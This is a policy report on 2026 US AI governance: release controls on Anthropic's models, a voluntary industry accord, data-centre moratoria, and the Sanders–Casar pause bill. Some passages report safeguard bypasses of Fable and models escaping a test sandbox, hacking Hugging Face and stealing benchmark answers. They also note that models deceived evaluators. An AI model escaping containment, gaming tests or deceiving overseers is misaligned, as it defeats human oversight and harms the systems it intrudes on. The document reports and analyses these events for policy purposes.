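The older US controls on chip exports to China fit the pattern badly. Since October 2022, American companies have needed licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Although these controls require permission and the executive branch issued them under a general export law, they outlasted Biden's presidency. Trump later allowed some sales that they had blocked. The controls probably lasted because they were justified on national security grounds. A licence or cap that politicians could present as a way of holding back China might therefore last longer than the eight cases suggest, but politicians could not defend a pause that applied equally to both countries in this way.

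The laws still in place are also recent. California's has been in force for 11 months, and New York's and Illinois's have not yet taken effect. None has faced a newly elected government that promised to repeal it, as Biden's order did before it was revoked.

Finally, most of these fights came before the politics of AI changed in 2026. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding ways to attack computer systems. Until then the Trump administration had mostly dismissed such risks and tried to override state safety laws. Federal controls on model releases followed. In June 2025 Cruz had been trying to stop the states from enforcing their AI laws, but by September 2026 he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, over a power to block unsafe models, as Stan reports.

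## Strict limits that were imposed: model release controls and data-centre moratoria

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest AI models, although Congress had passed no law on AI licensing. This was a release control, a government decision on whether, when or to whom a developer may make a finished model available. By October nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had stopped approving data centres, most of them through a moratorium, which is a temporary ban on approving or building new data centres in a given area. Both limits went further than the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they stopped companies from carrying out their plans.

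### How Fable and Mythos went offline

Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in April with its skill at hacking. By early May the leading laboratories were cooperating with the White House on a review process, partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The privacy association IAPP cites a Politico report that the administration was divided into three camps. David Sacks wanted to interfere as little as possible with innovation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions on models that foreign adversaries might use as weapons. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, preferred to let companies voluntarily give the government a first look at new models.

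On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that mostly gave Wiles and Bessent what they wanted. It asked developers to submit models for government review 30 days before release. An earlier version had asked for 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Ten days later the government turned to compulsion. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got round these safeguards and had Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation*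 (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive took the matter to Bessent. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so it had no obvious interest in harming the company.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban did not apply to American citizens, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

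Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. The company also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, so the company did not object to the power itself, but it complained that Commerce had acted without a transparent process set out in law.

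### The power that Commerce used

The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, Commerce can privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent such letters to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. American export law also treats the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule explains how the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

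The letter that ended the episode supports this reading. On 30 June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the two models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The United States had required that licence for 18 days.

This route had almost no veto points, since a single department could act in an evening without a vote or public notice. The act also exempts most such decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so a company has few grounds for a challenge beyond a constitutional claim. It is less clear who in the administration made the decision. Bessent had heard Amazon's complaint, and an American official confirmed that Commerce sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*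 (2026).

However, export controls on software have a poor record. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, noted that the government tried and failed to restrict powerful encryption in the 1990s. He had little sympathy for Anthropic, which had itself advertised how dangerous Mythos was. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, pointed out that the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China but would not let people in Britain use the best American models. This inconsistency might have made the order hard to defend for long.

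### How access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked, and the government did not explain why. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both, and Fable was available again on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious misuse quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for government testing. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to look for security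 risks and deal with them. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that he publicly described two weeks of work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

Commerce therefore took less than three weeks to get much of what a licensing authority would want. Anthropic had reason to settle quickly because it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and investors would have been wary of a company whose best products the government might switch off again.

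### GPT-5.6 and the fear of objecting

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 partners approved by the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone but had limited the launch at the government's request. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July, 12 days later. No published order required OpenAI to wait, but after what had happened to Anthropic, a request was enough to make it do so.

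Industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid even to press the White House for clarity, because lobbying too hard might bring export controls or other retaliation. They had reason to worry, given how the government had treated Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Some observers therefore saw the June order as further punishment. The evidence for this is mixed, because Amazon had reported a real weakness and the government soon restricted OpenAI as well.

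Orders aimed at one company at a time are also hard to resist collectively. While Fable was unavailable, its customers could go to OpenAI or Google, so neither company had much commercial reason to defend it. A compute cap imposed on every developer at once would give them all a reason to fight it.

The restrictions made the companies keener on formal rules, because firms that had expected to do without regulation now had some reason to prefer predictable rules to unpredictable ones. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, wanted Washington to write its process into an executive order or a law. Altman proposed an American-led international forum, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that would certify countries as well as companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

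Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, called the restrictions "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" and expected them to hurt companies' revenue, but they did not last long enough to do so. On 1 September Anthropic made an upgraded Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

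### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks it is. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. He concedes that no single step created a licence. But once Commerce had punished one developer, he argues, the others could no longer treat a "voluntary" review as optional. One senior AI executive made a similar complaint to Politico, calling the result a European-style licensing regime. (That is unfair to the European Union, whose AI Act requires no licence.)

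The administration describes its policy very differently. Trump's order of 2 June ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. When Politico asked about the industry's complaints, White House spokesperson Liz Huston cited faster permits for AI infrastructure and Trump's effort to stop state regulation, and said his goal was continued American dominance in AI. Axios reports that officials privately admit a completely hands-off approach would not work.

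Conner's view is more convincing for June and early July, when Commerce required Anthropic to get an actual licence and OpenAI waited for permission. What has happened since is harder to judge, because the administration reportedly completed its review framework in early August but kept it confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Developers may now be consulting officials about every important model or hardly at all.

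Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. He would still let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure, let companies challenge the decision in court and perhaps keep the right to overrule it. These safeguards would slow the government down, but they would also make the power more likely to survive, because a company is less likely to fight a decision it can appeal, and a new president would need Congress to remove the power.

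Even on Conner's account, a developer applies for this licence after training a model, in order to release it. ControlAI's proposed training licence would be required before any training run above a published threshold.

### The White House accord

The administration's next step was milder. On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. Amazon and Microsoft, which own some of the largest clusters, did not sign.

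The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

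None of these duties is legally binding. Regulators can sometimes act against a company that deceives customers with a public promise, but nobody can fine a signatory just for missing a deadline. These companies' binding duties come mainly from California's SB 53 and the European AI Act. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so a company that keeps its promise will have an auditor a year before any American law requires one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

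The companies may take the promises more seriously than the law requires, because the officials who supervise the accord belong to an administration that has already taken a model off the market. One of the task force's vice-chairs, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, had publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives. But the threat of removal depends on who holds office and how they feel about a company. Officials would also find it difficult to use against a developer that met every deadline, even if its audits were undemanding.

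### How far the moratoria have spread

Opposition to data centres grew very quickly in 2026. From 2023 to the end of June 2026, local governments adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria, most of them in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). On 7 October, ABC 10 News San Diego reported a total of nearly 500 communities (*Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). If the two counts are comparable, about two more communities acted each day between those dates. The total is still only a little over 1% of the roughly 39,000 counties, towns and cities in the United States.

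The local moratoria vary widely in length. Harpersville in Alabama stopped approvals for six months and Santa Fe County in New Mexico for 18 months. Independence County in Arkansas, which is worried about its water supply, will approve no data centres until after 2031. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), many of these places had received no application and wanted to write rules before a developer arrived.

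States have been more hesitant. New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul suspended permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. It can last up to a year while the state prepares permanent rules (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). Maine's legislature had passed one earlier, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a pause in connecting data centres to the grid. His opponent Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, had called for a full moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes the campaign. State legislators introduced more than 300 data-centre bills in 41 states this year, nearly twice as many as in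 2025, according to the think tank CBPP, though many dealt with costs or disclosure.

Congress has not passed a national moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that Trump has defended the industry.

On 3 November, voters in ten states chose some form of restriction or ban in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned them outright. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory. The results were so lopsided partly because measures usually reach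 the ballot where opponents have already organised. An October poll by Bowling Green State University is a better guide to wider opinion, and found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

### What the opponents want

Few of these voters seem to have been trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) names electricity costs, land use and local control as their main concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility bills and pollution, and links the votes to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers. Hochul justified New York's pause as a way to protect ratepayers, the environment, the grid and local communities.

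Both sides argue about jobs and tax revenue. Supporters promise employment and new infrastructure, and opponents reply that these benefits rarely arrive. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans resented politicians who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres may cost the state $3.3 billion.

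Some of the opposition to data centres also comes from hostility to the AI industry. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, presents the building boom as a grab for power by large technology companies that put profit before social benefit. Conner thinks that people increasingly express their distrust of AI as anger at data centres. Sanders linked the two openly, arguing that a pause would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. But people who distrust technology companies do not necessarily want to limit training runs. If a developer paid for its own power station, used little water and gave up its tax breaks, many opponents might accept the data centre and all the computing done there.

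### Do moratoria reduce computing power?

According to September headlines collected by Data Center Watch, local opposition had disrupted $68 billion of data-centre projects. That is about a twelfth of what the five largest cloud companies plan to invest in 2026. If a gigawatt of AI data centre costs roughly $40 billion with its chips, $68 billion would buy about 1.7 gigawatts, more than one and a half times the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site. But the comparison with annual investment overstates the effect, because developers spend a project's budget over several years, and many delayed projects will go ahead later or somewhere else.

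On 16 June, Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres after Google proposed a $2 billion one in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. The moratorium did not apply in Hermantown, so it could not reduce the computing power Google planned to install there. Google had chosen Hermantown before the moratorium, so the case doesn't prove that moratoria move projects, but it does show that a developer turned away by one town may only need to move to a neighbouring one.

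That gets harder as more towns refuse. Harpersville acted because developers had approached its neighbours, and each new moratorium gives the remaining towns a similar reason to worry. The computing power companies can install in a year is limited by both their chip supply and their powered sites, so moratoria reduce the national total only if sites are scarcer than chips. Suppose, for illustration, that companies can buy enough chips to use 8 gigawatts and have sites for 10. If moratoria block 1 gigawatt of sites, the companies can still install every chip. If moratoria block 4 gigawatts, only 6 remain, and a quarter of the chips must wait or go abroad. The first few hundred moratoria could therefore have had almost no effect on total compute while the next few hundred had a large one.

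Even an effective moratorium would not limit the size of a training run. Owners of existing sites can replace old chips with faster ones. Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, will keep running even if other Ohio towns block new buildings. Many exempt sites are also large enough to train a powerful model. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so a data centre just under New York's 50-megawatt limit could hold about 35,000 of them. Running at 35% of peak speed, those chips would reach the European Union's threshold in about nine and a half days. A site just under Conneaut's 25-megawatt limit would take about 19 days. The New York site would need about 16 months to match the training run for Grok 4, but a developer could finish sooner by using a larger cluster in another state.

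### Quick to impose, quick to end

| Limit | How the authorities imposed it | How long it lasts | What companies could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on Fable and Mythos | A private letter under export law | 18 days | Train new models and sell older ones |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | A government request | 12 days | Train new models and serve approved partners |
| White House accord | Voluntary signatures | No end date, but no penalty for leaving | Train and release models |
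| New York's moratorium | An order by the governor | Up to one year | Use existing sites, build smaller ones or go to another state |
| Bans in nine Ohio towns | Local votes | Until repealed | Use existing sites or build elsewhere |

Small towns have beaten some of the richest companies in the world, which is consistent with Olson's theory because the residents are the concentrated interest in a local dispute. A few thousand people expect noise and higher bills, and they can fill a council meeting, while the developer loses only one possible site. A national limit would reverse these positions, because the companies would have nowhere else in the country to build and most voters would live far from any data centre. The success of local moratoria is therefore weak evidence that a national compute cap could pass. Maine's veto and the caution of other governors suggest that moratoria are already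 harder to adopt at state level.

The limits also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Most moratoria expire on a fixed date, so opponents of data centres must win again to keep them. The bans in Ohio last until somebody repeals them, which is politically awkward after a public vote. The controls on Fable had no announced end date, which gave Commerce a strong bargaining position. But Lutnick could cancel them with one letter, and did so once he had the concessions he wanted.

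Release controls might slow training indirectly. If developers could not count on selling their best models, investors would put less money into building them. The order against Anthropic also kept its foreign employees from using Fable in their own research, which could have become a serious handicap had it lasted. But the order did not prohibit Anthropic from training a larger model. Export law lets the Commerce Department control who receives a technology, and it would be a poor basis for limiting work that American employees do inside an American company. Towns face a similar problem. They can refuse a data centre because they control land use, but they have little say over which computations run in one they have already approved.

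## How crises and elections have moved politicians

Campaigners for a pause have long hoped that an accident would persuade politicians where arguments had failed. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the protest group PauseAI, urges supporters to be ready to guide politicians to the group's proposals "in case a warning shot happens". In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, and less than four months later Americans elected a new Congress. These events give some evidence about whether alarm and elections can produce a strict compute rule.

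### How a focusing event works

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes likely when somebody joins the three during a "policy window", which a disaster or an election can open. Windows close quickly, but a workable proposal can take years to develop, so a politician who starts drafting after the disaster is often too late. The advantage goes to someone who already has a bill.

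In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, is concentrated in one place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The timing matters because an industry can usually manage a problem more easily while few outsiders know about it. Birkland also found that events have more effect when organised groups are ready to use them. Environmental organisations campaigned over oil spills, but few comparable groups existed for hurricanes and earthquakes.

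### Three earlier crises

The American drug law of 1962 fits Kingdon's account well. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry, mainly its prices, since 1959, and had introduced a bill in 1961. By June 1962 a Senate committee had weakened it badly, with help from President Kennedy's own officials. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Kennedy then backed a stronger bill and signed it on 10 October.

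Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a set time. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, passed that year, made companies wait for approval and prove that their drugs worked, and both requirements remain in force. But these requirements had little to do with thalidomide, which FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had already blocked under the old safety review. Congress passed reforms that Senator Estes Kefauver had already prepared, but left out his plan to make companies license their patents to rivals, which the industry had fought hard.

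A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Most studies have found no measurable effect on local people's health. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every reactor, so it could respond without a new law, and it issued no new operating licences for about 11 months. The House of Representatives voted down a six-month moratorium on construction permits, but the commission tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning, which made unfinished reactors slower and more expensive to complete. It did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. The accident explains only part of that gap, because reactor orders had collapsed several years earlier as growth in electricity demand slowed and costs rose.

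The case most like an AI pause began on 17 October 2014, when the White House stopped federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It only asked privately funded laboratories to join the pause. Scientists had argued about such work since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, staff at government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox, though none of these accidents involved the paused experiments. The order initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten. The pause ended after 38 months, when the government adopted a review process for new proposals. In May 2025, after the Covid-19 pandemic had revived the argument, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

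| Event | What was ready beforehand | What changed | How soon | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Kefauver's bill | Companies had to prove that drugs work and wait for approval | 87 days after the newspaper report | Still in force |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A regulator with licensing powers | A halt to operating licences, then stricter safety rules | Almost at once | 11 months for the halt, decades for many of the rules |
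| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | Scientists' proposals and control of research grants | A halt to federal funding, then case-by-case review | About four months | 38 months, with a new halt in 2025 |

In each case officials used a bill or power they already had, even when it fit the accident poorly. The statute also lasted much longer than either halt. Three famous cases can't show how often crises lead to new rules, since crises that changed nothing are easier to forget. But they suggest that an AI accident would do the most to bring about a pause if a bill was ready, or if a regulator already had the power to refuse a licence.

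### The warnings of summer 2026

In the July incident, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion several days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

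By Birkland's definition this was a rather weak focusing event. It was sudden and suggested worse to come, but the victim was a technology company and nobody was hurt. Most voters would have found it harder to picture than a child with birth defects. Other reports soon added to the alarm, however. Anthropic and Meta reviewed their records and reported that their models had also escaped control. News followed in August that AI had been used to create new viruses.

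In September the warnings came from people who had built the models. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that present models pose little risk but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Such warnings from insiders are hard to dismiss as exaggeration, but a legislator has no good way to check whether the figure should be 10% or 1%.

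Congress already had a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had published in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Bullock dates the change of mood in Washington to April, so the July incident reinforced a shift that had already begun. The incident did not resolve the dispute over state laws that was holding up the draft.

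### How politicians responded

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was the first to act. In a letter of 10 August, Sanders (2026) asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, and quoted each company's promises to stop if its technology became too dangerous. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if its models reached a "critical" capability level before strong safeguards were in place. Several outside experts told Nolan that the July incident may have shown that a model had reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. Sanders warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not.

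| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 10 August | Sanders asks three companies to pause |
| 3 September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 14 September | Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| 18 September | Governor Newsom orders faster implementation of a Californian law on independent oversight of AI companies |
| 22 September | Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announces a plan to regulate AI |
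| 23 September | Sanders and Casar publish their bill |
| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence |
| Early November | Trump says "I don't mind guardrails", if they do not leave America far behind China |
| 19 November | Trump says that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but opposes "any form of robust regulation" |

Republican leaders in Congress were in less of a hurry. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who has great influence over which bills get a vote, refused to "jump in". Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on the day that Sanders and Casar announced theirs. The milder bill would have the government's standards institute publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that nobody would have to follow them.

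Reports by the Associated Press, Reuters and Bloomberg show that Trump's remarks became friendlier to regulation within two months, but on 19 November he still opposed strong rules. By then he had agreed a voluntary accord with six AI companies, which let him respond without Congress. The politicians who moved furthest were mostly Democrats facing an election. The Associated Press's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) describes possible 2028 presidential candidates hurrying to publish AI plans. Some of the interest crossed party lines, and Sanders attended an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

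### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has three main parts: a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a lasting system of government approval.

The bill would forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system would qualify if it outperformed people in most fields or at most mental tasks, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by covering any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

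The wording matters because the best models may already be close to the ban's threshold. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor might have argued that the permanent ban covered a product already on sale. The later wording makes that harder to argue, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as "most" tasks.

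Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Existing models have deceived evaluators in controlled tests, so this clause, if read strictly, could affect companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence.

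The pause would begin immediately and cover advanced systems, which the bill's sponsors define as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to regulate work that the bill would stop. Every frontier developer trains systems far above that threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules.

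This could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later but had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. In the meantime, developers could try to get more out of runs just below the limit. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, such a run would match today's results from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run, after

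9 × log₂(5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁵) ≈ 51 months.

MIRI's estimate of a threefold gain each year gives about 43 months. A two-year pause could therefore hold reasonably well at a fixed threshold, unless AI made algorithmic research much faster.

Politics would determine how long the pause lasted. A president who disliked it could staff the department quickly and issue weak rules. Senators who liked it could delay confirming the department's head. The bill's sponsors would be relying on later officials to share their aims. The virus research pause also depended on later officials, and it ended when they agreed on a review process.

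After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development began and obtain final approval before releasing a model to the public. This resembles ControlAI's training licence but also controls release. According to the sponsors' summary, the department could also monitor frontier systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

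The bill has some support inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed it, though Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer. They went further than many of their colleagues. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers of the July letter on pacing did not want a pause.

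ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, argues that the bill would sacrifice visible medical and economic benefits to avoid dangers that remain mostly speculative. It also predicts that China would continue and gain a decisive lead. The July incident weakens the first argument because a model has now escaped from its developer, though the idea that such an escape could lead to human extinction is still speculative. The second argument is stronger because the bill would direct the State Department to seek international agreements but start the American pause without one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, objected to this.

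Even some groups worried about superintelligence did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". A bill with broad support in Congress can sometimes pass without such allies, but the Associated Press thought this one unlikely to succeed among Republicans who could not agree even on milder rules.

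### What the polls measured

Most Americans wanted more AI regulation before the July incident. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters that spring, 57% thought AI's risks were greater than its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). In October 2025, three quarters of 2,000 adults surveyed for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, already wanted strong regulation, according to *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

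Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research had proved them safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards. About two thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation therefore seem to have wanted some kind of rule more than a ban specifically.

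In September the polling firm Data for Progress described the Sanders–Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, and 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, while 25% opposed it. Respondents were not offered licensing or safety tests as alternatives. The result is similar to the 63% support for the ban in June, when the only other option was no regulation. Because the questions differed and the June poll had a margin of error of about four points, the five-point difference is weak evidence that the incident changed many minds.

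In a broader poll of adults, published by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 8 October, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the speed was about right and 8% that it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a September poll of voters, only half thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

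| When in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | 1,330 adults | Has government regulated AI too little? | 65% said yes | Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% |
| June | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation? | Ban, 63% to 17% | Not reported |
| June | The same voters | Mandatory standards or a ban? | Standards, 66% to 21% | Standards won 64% to 69% in each party |
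| September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support for the Sanders–Casar bill | 68% to 25% | Democrats 72%, Republicans 63% |
| Published in October | Adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% said yes | Concern in both parties |

None of this shows that people would change their vote over a pause. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) surveyed 1,100 likely voters on 19 and 20 July, and 84% named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their most important issue. The remaining 16% covered all other issues, including AI. A voter can support a pause but care more about food prices, and so choose a candidate who opposes the pause.

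Politicians might nonetheless see a chance to win support on AI. Few people in the October poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. In the June survey, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. The first party to gain voters' trust on AI might keep it, but proposing safety tests would be a less risky way to seek that trust than proposing a pause.

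### Money and votes in the midterms

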